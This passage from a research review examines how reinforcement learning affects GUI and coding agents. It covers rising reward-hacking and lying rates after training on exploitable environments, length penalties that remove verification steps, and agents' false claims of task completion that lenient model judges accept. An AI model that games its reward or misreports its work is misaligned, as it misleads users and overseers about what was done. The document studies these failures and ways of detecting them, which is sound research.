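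Training on the exploitable environments raised the original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate from 3% to 38% on one of these tests, Impossible-LiveCodeBench. The two variants also learned to hack, despite the rule against it. Their rates were much lower after ordinary coding training. The table also gives results from MASK, which pressures a model to say things it believes are false.

| Measure and variant | After ordinary coding training | After training on exploitable environments |
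|---|---|---|
| Hacking, assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Hacking, value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% |
| Lying, assigned rules (18.6% before) | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Lying, value-grounded rules (18.2% before) | 22.7% | 20.0% |

On another test, Impossible-SWEbench, ordinary coding training reduced hacking in both variants. But the value-grounded variant's hacking rate rose to 6.4% on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, and the assigned-rules variant's rose from 23% to 30% on a set of mostly non-coding tasks. Lying also rose in both variants, even though the ordinary training had no deliberate loophole.

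The control is imperfect because its tasks differ from the exploitable ones, so the comparison changes more than the reward. The researchers also ran it only once for each variant, and they made every task in the other condition exploitable, whereas a GUI training set might have flaws in only some of its checkers. Still, reinforcement learning in general can't easily explain a jump to 52% with one kind of coding training and no change with another.

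In a separate experiment with a more closely matched control, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to about 60% of new requests of this kind, up from at most 1.4%. When the researchers replaced the rewarded harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the rest of the training the same, the rate rose only to roughly 8%. The reward for harmful answers therefore accounts for most of the increase, and the rest of the training for a smaller part.

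The choice of reward also affected the results in the image study by Yao and colleagues. When they used a reward that included a comparison with reference answers, average quality rose at every model size instead of falling. The smallest model's hacking rate was 25.5%, compared with 42.6% under the reward that favored refusals, and the largest model's was 11.9%, compared with 18.3%. The learning algorithm matters too. With an extreme reward for one exact refusal phrase, GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes, while RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, produced rates of 67% to 68%.

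The same study has evidence that a taught habit can fade when the reward ignores it. Character training had also taught the variants to prefer American companies, and they initially chose them almost every time. After training on ordinary bug fixing, where the reward had nothing to do with countries, the assigned-rules variant chose them 59.5% of the time and the value-grounded variant 77.0%. However, a taught preference for certain cheeses mostly survived the different kinds of training. If a GUI agent's checking habit can fade in the same way, repairing the reward checker might keep the agent from learning exploits but not preserve the habit.

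### How much identical training runs can differ

Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if it rests on one training run. The most detailed measurements of variation between runs for a GUI agent come from *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, which trained a model with 35 billion parameters to add missing actions on copies of real websites. The tasks included stopping after placing an order, clicking an empty form field, and, the hardest, clicking a filter for remote jobs. The training relied heavily on imitating a stronger model's corrections, sometimes combined with GRPO, so runs with a pure outcome reward might vary more or less.

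For each task, the researchers collected three separate batches of training attempts and trained on each batch with eight random seeds, the numbers that initialize a program's random choices. They then measured how often the trained agent produced the right action on screens from new attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical model divided the variation among its possible sources, with these standard deviations:

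| Source of variation | Stopping | Form field | Job filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training attempts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Random seed | 0.07 | 0.065 | 0.12 |
| Remaining differences between runs | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Screens in the test | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Repeating the test | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The total variance is the sum of the squared contributions. For the job filter, the batch accounts for 48% of the variance (0.26² ÷ (0.26² + 0.12² + 0.22² + 0.10²)) and the seed for about 10%. Rerunning the training with new seeds on the same data would therefore miss much of the uncertainty. Drawing subsets from one batch instead of collecting new batches halved the measured spread on this task from 0.36 to 0.18, and the runs that almost completely failed no longer appeared.

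Ten runs on the job filter seemed to fall into two groups, with about 40% near a rate of 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The evidence for two groups is suggestive (p = 0.07). If the groups are real, few runs have a rate close to the average.

This variation had already misled the researchers. An earlier draft reported that the agent never clicked the filter on 14 test screens after four attempts at training, and concluded that training could not teach this action. The researchers retracted the claim after five more runs of one of the methods gave rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. They also withdrew a curve that showed the success rate of another repair rising from 0.47 to 0.82 as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. Repeating the experiment with three sets of data gave averages of 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40, with no steady rise.

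*Teach it to stop, not just to click* estimates how often a real improvement would look like a loss because of variation between runs. Its example is a published gain of 7.7 percentage points on AndroidWorld. If each run has a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 30 × √2 ≈ 42 points. Assuming a normal distribution, a true gain of 7.7 points would then look like a loss about 43% of the time. The paper gives a range of 33% to 44%, depending on the method of calculation.

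That range applies only when runs vary as much as they did on the hardest task, where the measure was how often the agent chose one particular action. A success rate averaged over all of AndroidWorld's tasks may vary much less. If the standard deviation were 3 points instead of 30, the same gain would appear as a loss less than 4% of the time.

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the effect size. Five runs or fewer are enough to show that the repairs work at all, but it would take about 46 runs of each to tell apart two of the more variable repairs that differ by 18 points. A habit such as asking before overwriting a file is also measured as the rate of one particular action, so small changes in it could be just as hard to establish.

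Testing one trained model more often doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. Højmark and colleagues used about 300 attempts for each promise-breaking rate, which gives a precise rate only for the o3 checkpoint tested. The gap's growth from 16 to 78 points is harder to attribute to chance than a shift of a few points would be, but large differences between runs do occur. In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, one assigned-rules model still chose the cheeses it had learned to prefer on 359 of 360 questions after training on exploitable environments. When the same training was repeated, the rate was 46.4%.

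## Shorter trajectories and skipped checks

GUI agents often take fewer steps per task after reinforcement learning. This is usually an improvement, because every step takes time and gives the agent another chance to click the wrong thing. But some of the dropped steps may be checks, and a step count doesn't distinguish a useful check from a wasted click. Published training curves show steps and written reasoning falling as reward rises. The evidence that agents also check less is weaker and comes mostly from reward formulas that favor short attempts.

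### What a falling step count can mean

Before training, an agent might complete the spreadsheet task in ten steps. It takes two steps to open and close the wrong menu, five to change B7 to 450 and save the file, two to close and reopen the file to check the number, and one to end the attempt. Training could remove the steps in the wrong menu, shorten the reasoning the agent writes before each action, or remove the check.

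Now suppose the save fails without an error message. The screen still shows 450, but the file on disk contains the old number.

| Change during training | Steps | Result when the save fails silently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | The agent reopens the file, sees the old number and can try again |
| Less wandering | 8 | The same |
| Less written reasoning | 10 | The same, if the agent still notices the old number |
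| No checking steps | 8 | The agent reports success and leaves the old number in the file |

When the save works, all four versions of the agent succeed. The version that stopped wandering and the version that stopped checking also take the same number of steps, so they can't be distinguished by success rate or step count.

The loss of checks is the only clearly unwanted change, and mainly where an action can fail without a visible sign. If the program reliably confirms each save, reopening the file to check adds little. Shorter reasoning is harder to judge, because an agent that writes less may have stopped comparing the new screenshot with what it expected, or may still compare them without writing it down.

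The average step count can also fall because the agent succeeds more often, even if its successful attempts stay the same. If successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 30, the average is 20 steps at a success rate of 50% and 14 at 80%. A fair comparison therefore has to use tasks that the agent solves both before and after training.

### The curves for UI-TARS-2

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (September 2025) describes an agent that ByteDance trained to find information on websites, to operate websites more generally, and to play browser games. The training curves show that reward rose in all three settings. The average length of the reasoning at each step fell steadily in both website settings, and the number of steps per task fell in general website operation.

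The developers interpret both declines as gains in efficiency. They suggest that the agent learned how the tasks work and explored less, and that it no longer needed long deliberation once it could predict the right action. In the games, reasoning grew longer when the agent reached a harder level and shortened again as it mastered that level, which fits this explanation.

Other results also suggest that the agent did not simply collapse into minimal routines. Its success rate on OSWorld still rose when the developers allowed it more steps, so it could use the extra steps. Its output often became more random during training on websites and games, whereas training on pure reasoning tasks often makes output less random.

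None of these measurements shows which steps disappeared. An agent can use a larger budget to explore more menus and still never reopen a saved file to check it. More varied output may not include more checks either.

The reward may also have shortened the attempts directly. ByteDance used length penalties in "certain scenarios", which may have included the general website tasks, to discourage the agent from stopping too early or continuing forever. The developers also note that agents often make longer attempts during reinforcement learning when the budget allows, which a step budget in the reward can prevent.

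The judge for the general website tasks could have encouraged some checks. It received the text of the whole attempt but only the last five screenshots, and a final check could make the result visible in them. This would preserve checking as a habit only if the judge rejected attempts that lacked such evidence, and ByteDance found that it still passed a fairly high share of failed attempts.

### Step counts in later work

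*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that attempts got shorter after reinforcement learning. The median fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. When the researchers read pairs of attempts at the same task by the original and trained models, they found that the trained model was more careful. It implemented the whole specification and, before editing anything, identified what had to keep working.

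A model can therefore take fewer steps while being more careful, at least in programming. But the researchers concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, where harmful skipping of checks is least likely to show up. It would be easier to find on tasks that only the original model passed, or on tasks that both passed but where the trained model took more risks.

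*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) compares a computer-use agent after imitation training and after reinforcement learning. The share of attempts with at least one turn of 8,000 or more tokens fell from 24.3% after imitation to 9.1% after reinforcement learning, close to the 7.4% for GLM-5.2, the model the agent had imitated. In this case, reinforcement learning mostly removed the excess of long turns that imitation had introduced. On the three benchmarks where reinforcement learning helped most, the reinforcement-learning version also gained more than the imitation version from having 120 steps instead of 40, so it had not simply learned to stop sooner.

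Some agents can run code as well as click, which changes what a step count measures. One script can replace a dozen clicks, and one command can check a file that would otherwise take several steps to reopen. *OS-Helix* (2026) reports that its desktop agent shifted toward heavy use of code in early experiments. Its training algorithm, GSPO, a relative of GRPO, compares the old and new probabilities of a whole attempt, and a single long piece of code could dominate that comparison. The developers changed the algorithm to give every step equal weight, regardless of how many tokens it contained. Because the shift came from how the algorithm weighted tokens, a change in an agent's mix of steps does not necessarily mean that the new mix earns more reward.

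Comparing success rates before and after training isn't enough to identify which steps an agent dropped. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) compares its agents before and after reinforcement learning with the same tasks, tools and step limit. Its largest model improved from 85.9% to 88.6% on OSWorld-Verified. The gain didn't come from a higher step limit, but the agent could have used its steps differently after training.

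### A reward that counts every step

An outcome reward alone doesn't penalize checks unless they make the agent run out of steps. For example, *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and subtracts 0.5 for malformed actions. Some developers add a penalty for trajectory length, which every check increases.

Ye, Han and colleagues (2026), in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, describe such a reward for a phone agent from the manufacturer vivo. A model judge counts the sub-goals that the task requires (N_nec) and the ones that the agent reached (N_done). With T as the number of steps, the reward for the attempt is

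reward = ½ × N_done/N_nec + ½ × N_nec/T

The first half rewards progress and the second half discourages detours. For a task with four sub-goals, the formula gives these results:

| Attempt | Steps | Progress half | Length half | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches all four sub-goals | 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reaches all four and makes two checks | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Reaches only three | 6 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

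The two checks lower the reward by 0.05, so the careful attempt scores slightly below the one that leaves a quarter of the task undone. Asking the user a question would also count as a step.

A check can still increase the agent's reward by catching a mistake. Failing one of four sub-goals lowers the reward by 0.125, so two checks that together lower it by 0.05 are worthwhile if they prevent such a failure in more than 40% of attempts. This assumes that the repair takes no extra steps and that the judge would have detected the mistake. When a file save fails silently, the judge may not detect the failure unless the agent reopens the file. An agent that never reopens it could then receive full credit, and the check would only lower its reward.

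The outcome also depends on what the judge considers necessary. If it counts verification as a fifth sub-goal, the ten-step attempt with checks scores 0.75 and the eight-step attempt without them scores 0.71, so the same formula would encourage checking.

Ye and colleagues add a separate reward for each step. The judge rates a step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. The training algorithm subtracts the attempt's mean rating from each step's rating and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge rates eight steps as necessary and two checks as useless, each check gets (0 − 0.8) ÷ 0.4 = −2. If it rates the checks as necessary and two other steps as useless, each check gets +0.5. The step reward could therefore offset or reinforce the length term.

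The report describes no case in which the agent learned to skip checks or sub-goals. Reinforcement learning on live devices raised the success rate on one of the team's own benchmarks from 74.9% to 82.0%. This increase suggests that some safeguard limits the length term. Taken literally, the formula would give a reward of 2 to an agent that stopped after one step with nothing done, and an agent that exploited this would fail almost every task. The team also used a KL penalty, which could help preserve a habit of checking. But the experiments measured success rates, which would barely change if the agent stopped checking on tasks where actions rarely fail.

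### Two other rewards for efficiency

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, use a milder length term that applies only to successful attempts. A failure gets 0, and a success gets

reward = 1 − α × (T − T_min)/T

where T_min is the length of the shortest successful attempt at the same task and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. An agent can't gain from this reward by abandoning the task, since only successes earn anything. It can still gain by skipping a check. With α = 1, a ten-step success gets 0.8 if another attempt succeeded in eight.

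This can make a useful check lower the average reward, even though an outcome reward alone would favor it. The agent in the earlier example succeeds 70% of the time with a check and 60% without it. If the check lengthens its attempts from eight steps to ten, and an eight-step success is always available for comparison, then with α = 1 the average reward is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with the check and 0.60 without it. With α = 0.5, the average reward with the check is 0.63, which is still higher than without it.

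Even a tiny length term can have a large effect in groups where every attempt succeeds. Suppose four of eight successful attempts include the check. A plain outcome reward is the same for all eight, so the group contributes nothing to the update. If the reward includes a length term, GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, so the attempts without the check get an advantage of +1 and those with it get −1, almost regardless of α. An agent that already succeeds on most tasks produces many such groups.

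Xu and colleagues introduced the length term because they believe that equal rewards favor long attempts, which contribute more steps to the update. Their published loss function divides each attempt's total by its number of steps, which should cancel that effect. Their experiments still suggest that the term helps somewhat. On AndroidWorld, the agent succeeded 71.1% of the time with the term and 69.1% without it. When the agent was trained without reusing earlier successful attempts, the rates were 63.6% with the term and 58.5% without it.

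The length term also made attempts shorter at every level of task difficulty. Even on tasks that both versions failed, the version with the length term more often took fewer steps. On those tasks, it may have spent less time going in circles, or it may have stopped before noticing that something was wrong, but it didn't find a more efficient solution.

In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a success by a factor that decays exponentially with the number of steps, within fixed limits, partly so that the agent can still learn from a group of attempts that all succeed. They also observe that agents trained with sparse rewards often give up early, so they penalize failed attempts more if they end sooner. With a limit of 25 steps, a failure after 5 steps gets 80% of the maximum penalty and one after 20 steps gets 20%. An extra check therefore lowers the reward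 for an attempt that succeeds but reduces the penalty for one that fails.

Replacing this reward with 1 for success and 0 for failure lowered success on AndroidWorld from 30.0% to 23.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 44.8% to 35.5% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The comparison appears to remove both the penalty for early failure and the bonus for short successes, so it doesn't separate their effects. In one example, training also made the agent more thorough. Before reinforcement learning, it created a calendar event without the requested description or end time, and afterward it filled in both.

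### Training agents to collect evidence

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes proof of completion part of the task. Its phone agent ends an attempt by selecting steps from its own history as evidence, each consisting of an action and the screen that followed it. A model judge sees only this evidence and the agent's final message, and must assume that anything missing from the evidence didn't happen.

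If the history contains no good evidence, the agent may take extra actions to create some. *SmartSnap* gives the example of installing a browser extension. The dialog box disappears after the agent clicks "Add extension", but this doesn't prove that the installation worked, so the agent can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar. Under *SmartSnap*, this check can earn reward even when the installation would have succeeded without it.

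The agent gets 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the evidence shows that it completed the task. Evidence of a failure also counts as relevant, so the agent can earn the 0.2 by showing that a setting is still wrong. The judge evaluates each submission three times and accepts it if at least two evaluations agree. A small penalty for each item keeps the agent from submitting too many screens, and the agent loses 1 point for badly formatted output.

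The researchers trained four models on 726 tasks and tested them on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks. The agents read a text description of each screen instead of a screenshot.

| Model | Prompting only | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

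Imitation training on demonstrations with evidence also worked better than training on an existing set without it, which gave the same models success rates of 20% to 22%. But the two sets differed in other ways, including the models that produced them. The main results don't include reinforcement learning with an ordinary outcome reward, so they can't show how much of the later gain came from collecting evidence.

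The number of turns per attempt fell during reinforcement learning for every model, although collecting evidence might be expected to make attempts longer. The amount of evidence settled at about 1.5 items per attempt. Cai and colleagues attribute the shorter attempts to greater efficiency and note that the agents saw each training task twice. The agents may have saved more turns by taking fewer aimless steps than they added by making extra checks.

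The agents may also have made few extra checks. LLaMA 3.1 learned to submit only its last screen. For a task such as turning on the dark theme, that screen shows the switch in the right position, so the agent can prove success without another action. The training curves show the number of turns and items of evidence, but not how many actions were taken to create evidence. *SmartSnap* therefore shows that agents can learn to present proof without taking longer, but it doesn't show how often they learned to look for proof that wasn't already on the screen.

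A stricter judge could encourage checks without asking the agent to select evidence. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgment of an attempt among several models, one of which reviews the evidence for gaps, such as the lack of any check that the final state persisted. In the spreadsheet task, this reviewer could point out that the agent never reopened the file.

With the reviewer, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were correct rose from 85.7% to 92.8% on a set of 1,409 attempts. But the judge also recognized fewer of the true successes, 82.3% instead of 88.4%. Some of the additional rejections might be attempts that succeeded without leaving enough proof. Those rejections would give agents more reason to check, but would also make the reward noisier for agents that do the task correctly.

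### How to measure lost checks

To find out whether training removes useful checks, researchers would need to label which steps are checks in attempts from before and after reinforcement learning. Looking up a phone number before sending a message wouldn't count as a check, because the agent needs the number to continue. The paired reading in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* is a good method to follow, but the pairs should include tasks that both versions of the agent solved and tasks that only the earlier version solved.

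The second part is a set of tasks in which an action sometimes fails silently. For example, a test environment could discard a save without an error message, or remove a new calendar event after the agent returns to the main screen. The agent must be able to discover the failure and repair it. Matching tasks without a fault would show how often the agent makes checks that turn out to be unnecessary. A more efficient agent would skip a check only when the screen already confirms the result.

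The main result would be the share of silent failures that the agent discovers before it ends the attempt. With 200 faulty attempts per checkpoint, a drop from 60% to 50% would be about twice its standard error. Attributing that drop to the reward would require several training runs with a length term in the reward and several without one.

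## Claims that a task is done when it is not

An agent that skips its last check often ends the attempt by reporting success. If the task isn't done, the report is a false completion claim. GUI agents make such claims often, and the model judges that developers use in training accept many of them, so an agent could learn that claiming success earns reward. But the published counts of false claims don't compare agents before and after reinforcement learning, and ByteDance found no obvious harm from training UI-TARS-2 with a lenient judge.

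### How attempts end

An attempt at the spreadsheet task can end in several ways besides a true report of success:

| Ending | File on disk | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| False completion claim | Old number | Success |
| Admission of failure | Old number | Failure |
| Running out of steps | Old number | None |
| Carrying on after finishing | New number, until a later action changes it | None yet |

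An agent can also make the opposite error and keep working after the task is done, which can do damage. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, an agent on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr usually placed the right order, but sometimes kept going and placed another.

A completion claim is false if it doesn't match the state of the machine, regardless of what the agent concluded from the screen. Some false claims occur because the agent misread the screen. In the same study, an agent on a copy of the job site Indeed never switched on the filter for remote jobs because it believed, according to its reasoning, that the filter was already on. Adding a stronger model's hint with the exact place to click didn't help. If this agent had then reported success, the report would have been false but consistent with its reasoning. An agent could also read an error message and report success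 anyway.

Many cases probably lie in between, where the agent has no evidence either way. *Agentic Reward Modeling* describes an attempt to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opened the notification panel, saw that the switch was off and tried to click it. The panel closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported that it had turned the mode on, though the panel may have timed out or the click may have missed.

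A second agent, acting as the judge, found nothing decisive in the screenshots, so it inspected the live machine. A desktop notification cast doubt on the claim. The judge then found the panel and saw that the switch was still off, which shell commands confirmed.

The first agent treated an attempted click as a completed task. It had not hidden a failure it saw or misread a visible switch. Reopening the panel would have prevented the claim, but reading the screenshots more accurately would not have.

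### How often agents claim success after failing

In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counts of false completion. Their system, VLAA-GUI, adds modules to an existing model that check for completion, break out of loops and look up instructions. With Claude Opus 4.6 it solved 77.5% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, and they describe false completion as the dominant remaining failure. The counts are for two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with which the full system solved 71.7% and 68.8% of tasks.

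These are the results on 361 tasks without the module that checks for completion. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model and step limit | False completion claims | Share of failed tasks | Other failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps | 73 | 53.7% | about 63 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 98 | 88.3% | about 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 | 95.5% | about 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 | 38.7% | about 100 |
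| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 | 80.2% | about 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 | 91.9% | about 9 |

With a limit of 100 steps, nearly every failure ends in a claim of success, whereas with 15 steps, many attempts are cut off before the agent can claim anything. Raising the limit turns some of those attempts into successes and others into false claims, so the share of failures with a false claim rises steeply even though the model is the same. Reinforcement learning could produce a similar rise just by making an agent faster. A fair comparison of the agent before and after training would therefore need a limit high enough that both versions almost always end the attempt themselves.

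Some of the claims may also be true. For *Agentic Reward Modeling*, two annotators rechecked the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that OSWorld's programs had scored as failures, and agreed that 34 of them, about a fifth, were successes. In one, the agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the program's list of accepted names. If the same proportion applied to Sonnet 4.6's failures with 100 steps, about 24 of its 105 apparently false claims would be true. The remaining 81 would still make up 94% of the real failures.

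None of this shows that reinforcement learning caused the false claims. Han and colleagues tested finished commercial models and had no earlier checkpoints to compare them with. Imitation training could also produce false claims. Lai and colleagues, for example, kept only successful trajectories for imitation training, so their model would have seen few if any examples of an agent reporting failure.

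### Why claiming success can pay

Training can favor claims of success over admissions of failure even when the checker is perfectly accurate. Suppose five of eight attempts at a task succeed and end with a report of success. Of the three failed attempts, two also end with a report of success and one with an admission of failure. Under GRPO, each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.77 and each failed attempt has −1.29. The seven reports of success therefore average +0.18, while the admission has −1.29.

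If the screen shows whether the task is done, the agent can learn to tell success from failure. Claiming success and admitting failure then get the same penalty on screens that show a failure. But if the last screen looks the same either way, as in the "Do Not Disturb" case, the agent learns that reporting success earns more reward on average. Tasks on which "failure" is the right answer, like the 30 infeasible ones in OSWorld, counter this by rewarding reports of failure.

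A judge that accepts false claims strengthens the incentive to make them. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of such judges. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks for websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and other annotators checked them and kept about 800. Agents from four model families attempted these tasks. Three people independently labeled each attempt after reading every screenshot, thought and action, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The resulting dataset has 1,019 attempts, 43% of them successful.

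Sun and colleagues then had 27 models judge the attempts. The table shows four of the models. Each model received the text of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the last five screenshots. The hard set contains 284 attempts, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge | True successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures accepted in the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
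| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two-thirds of all wrong verdicts. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Because 57% of the attempts were failures, the ratio would have been 1.3 to one if the judges had misjudged failures and successes at the same rate.

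*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* also found high false positive rates, at least 45% for the judge from WebVoyager, a web agent benchmark, and at least 22% for WebJudge. Its own judge, the Universal Verifier, had a rate close to zero and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Giving the older judges the same underlying model helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from the Universal Verifier's design. The two studies used different attempts, so the Universal Verifier's rate can't be compared directly with the 11.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

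### Whether judges believe the agent or the screen

Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying on the agent's own account. They changed one part of the judge's input at a time and counted how many verdicts flipped:

| Change to the judge's input | Verdicts that flipped | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No text from the agent | 22.7% | 7.2 points |
| No reasoning, but actions kept | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
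| Different screenshots, or no marker showing clicks | 5–7% | under 0.5 points |
| Same input, judged again with some randomness | 6–9% | little change |

The text matters more than the choice of screenshots, since using different screenshots changed no more verdicts than running the judge again. But the judges always had at least one screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would judge without any.

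Removing the text also doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim. It made judges less accurate overall, so the text is more often informative than misleading. Much of its value seems to come from the record of actions, such as what the agent typed into a web form several screens earlier. A direct test would change only the agent's closing message.

Such a test would also measure how much more often each judge accepts a failed run when the agent confidently claims success than when it admits failure. *OSReward* gives only one acceptance rate for all failed runs. *Gaming the Judge* suggests that such a difference exists, but nobody has measured it across the 27 judges.

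Cost can push developers toward lenient judges. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. These would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 or $2,300 from GPT-5.5. A large company could easily afford that for one run, but an academic group might not be able to afford it for many. Sun and colleagues trained a small judge for such groups, OS-Shepherd-9B, which would produce the same number of verdicts for about $68.

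The judge model was trained on about 97,000 judgments on which nearly all of several strong judges had agreed, and then by reinforcement learning on false successes. After training, the share of failures it accepted as successes fell from 40.1% to 14.0%, and from 85.9% to 42.4% in the hard set. The share of real successes it accepted also fell, from 98.9% to 86.6%.

### The counter-evidence from UI-TARS-2

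UI-TARS-2 is the best evidence that a lenient judge does not necessarily spoil training. ByteDance used a version of UI-TARS-2 itself to judge attempts at general website tasks. On 300 attempts that people had labeled, this judge got an F1 score of 83.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted). The main concern was false positives, or failed attempts that the judge accepted, which ByteDance describes as relatively frequent.

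An F1 score doesn't determine the false positive rate. If half of the 300 attempts were successes and the judge accepted 95% of them, an F1 of 83.8 would mean that it also accepted about 32% of the failures. If it accepted only 85% of the successes, it would have accepted about 18% of the failures. At either rate, an agent could often earn reward by falsely claiming that a task is done.

Even so, the developers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking. The agent also improved over its imitation-trained version on benchmarks scored by programs, which a persuasive report can't influence. Its success rate rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. An agent that had learned only to fool its judge would not have improved on these tests. Similarly, *Agentic Reward Modeling* trained an agent with several judges, including one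 that saw only the final screenshot, and the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose with every judge.

ByteDance's explanation is that failed attempts contain many correct steps. When the judge passes such an attempt by mistake, training reinforces the correct steps along with the wrong ones, and the benefit outweighs the harm. This plausibly explains the success rate. In the "Do Not Disturb" attempt, for example, opening the notification panel was correct, and an undeserved reward would make the agent more likely to do it again.

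But the same reward would reinforce the false claim at the end. The useful steps and the claim happen on different screens, so an agent that gets better at opening the panel can still declare success after the panel has disappeared. If the agent gets most of the steps right but stops too soon, its success rate and the share of its failures that end in a false claim could rise together.

Training with a fallible judge can teach an agent useful skills and dishonest reporting at the same time. Suppose that a save has failed and the judge gives a reward of 1 for 90% of true successes, 30% of false claims of success and no admissions of failure. An agent that finds and repairs the fault receives 0.9 on average, compared with 0.3 for claiming success straight away, so training favors the repair. If the agent can't repair the fault, it receives 0.3 on average for a false claim and nothing for admitting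 failure, so training favors the false claim.

The inspection by hand might not have revealed this, because a false claim after an honest attempt looks like an ordinary mistake, and inspectors looking for tricks could easily pass over it. ByteDance gives no count of false claims before and after training, although it had both versions of the agent and could have measured them. On OSWorld, failures fell from 57.0 to 52.5 per 100 tasks. If, hypothetically, the share of failures that ended in a false claim had risen from 80% to 90%, false claims would have risen from 46 to 47 per 100 tasks despite the higher success rate.

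### Judges that look for themselves

The most direct remedy is a judge that inspects the machine after the agent has stopped. The judge in *Agentic Reward Modeling* starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or operates the interface. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions, so the agent's reasoning is less likely to mislead the judge.

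This judge accepted about 11% of the failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, based on its precision and recall against human labels. Another judge, built on the same model, read the actions and the last 15 screenshots but had no access to the machine, and it accepted about 24%. The ability to operate the interface mattered most. Without it, the first judge's agreement with OSWorld's programs fell from 83.1% to 79.4%, while removing its command-line and Python tools lowered agreement only to 82.0%.

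Inspection works only if the judge checks the right evidence. *VeriCUA* describes a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, although one slide without notes would have been enough to show that the task had failed.

*VeriCUA* therefore trains the judge to choose its checks. The judge lists what must be true for the task to be complete and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A separate model, which this training doesn't change, inspects the unresolved items in at most two rounds. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge most for a correct verdict without an inspection and somewhat less for a correct verdict after one. It penalizes a wrong verdict more if there was no inspection, and it penalizes failing to reach a verdict most. This encourages the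 judge to use inspections only when the answer is unclear.

The judge practised only on OSWorld. The researchers then compared its verdicts with those of program checkers on three benchmarks:

| Judge | Desktop (OSWorld) | Phone (MobileWorld) | Web (WebArena-Verified) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Prompted 4-billion-parameter model | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
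| The same model after training | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Training improved the small model, which then matched GPT-5.4 on OSWorld and beat it elsewhere. But it still disagreed with the program checker on more than a third of the web tasks. The agreement rate counts accepting a failed task and rejecting a completed one as the same error, so the table doesn't show how many false claims the judge accepted.

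The evidence that a better judge produces a better agent is weaker. When the researchers used the trained judge for reinforcement learning, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries rose by 3.21 percentage points overall (nine of 280 tasks) and by 5.40 points on tasks involving several applications (four of 74). Differences between training runs could explain gains of this size. The researchers also didn't measure false claims by the agent.

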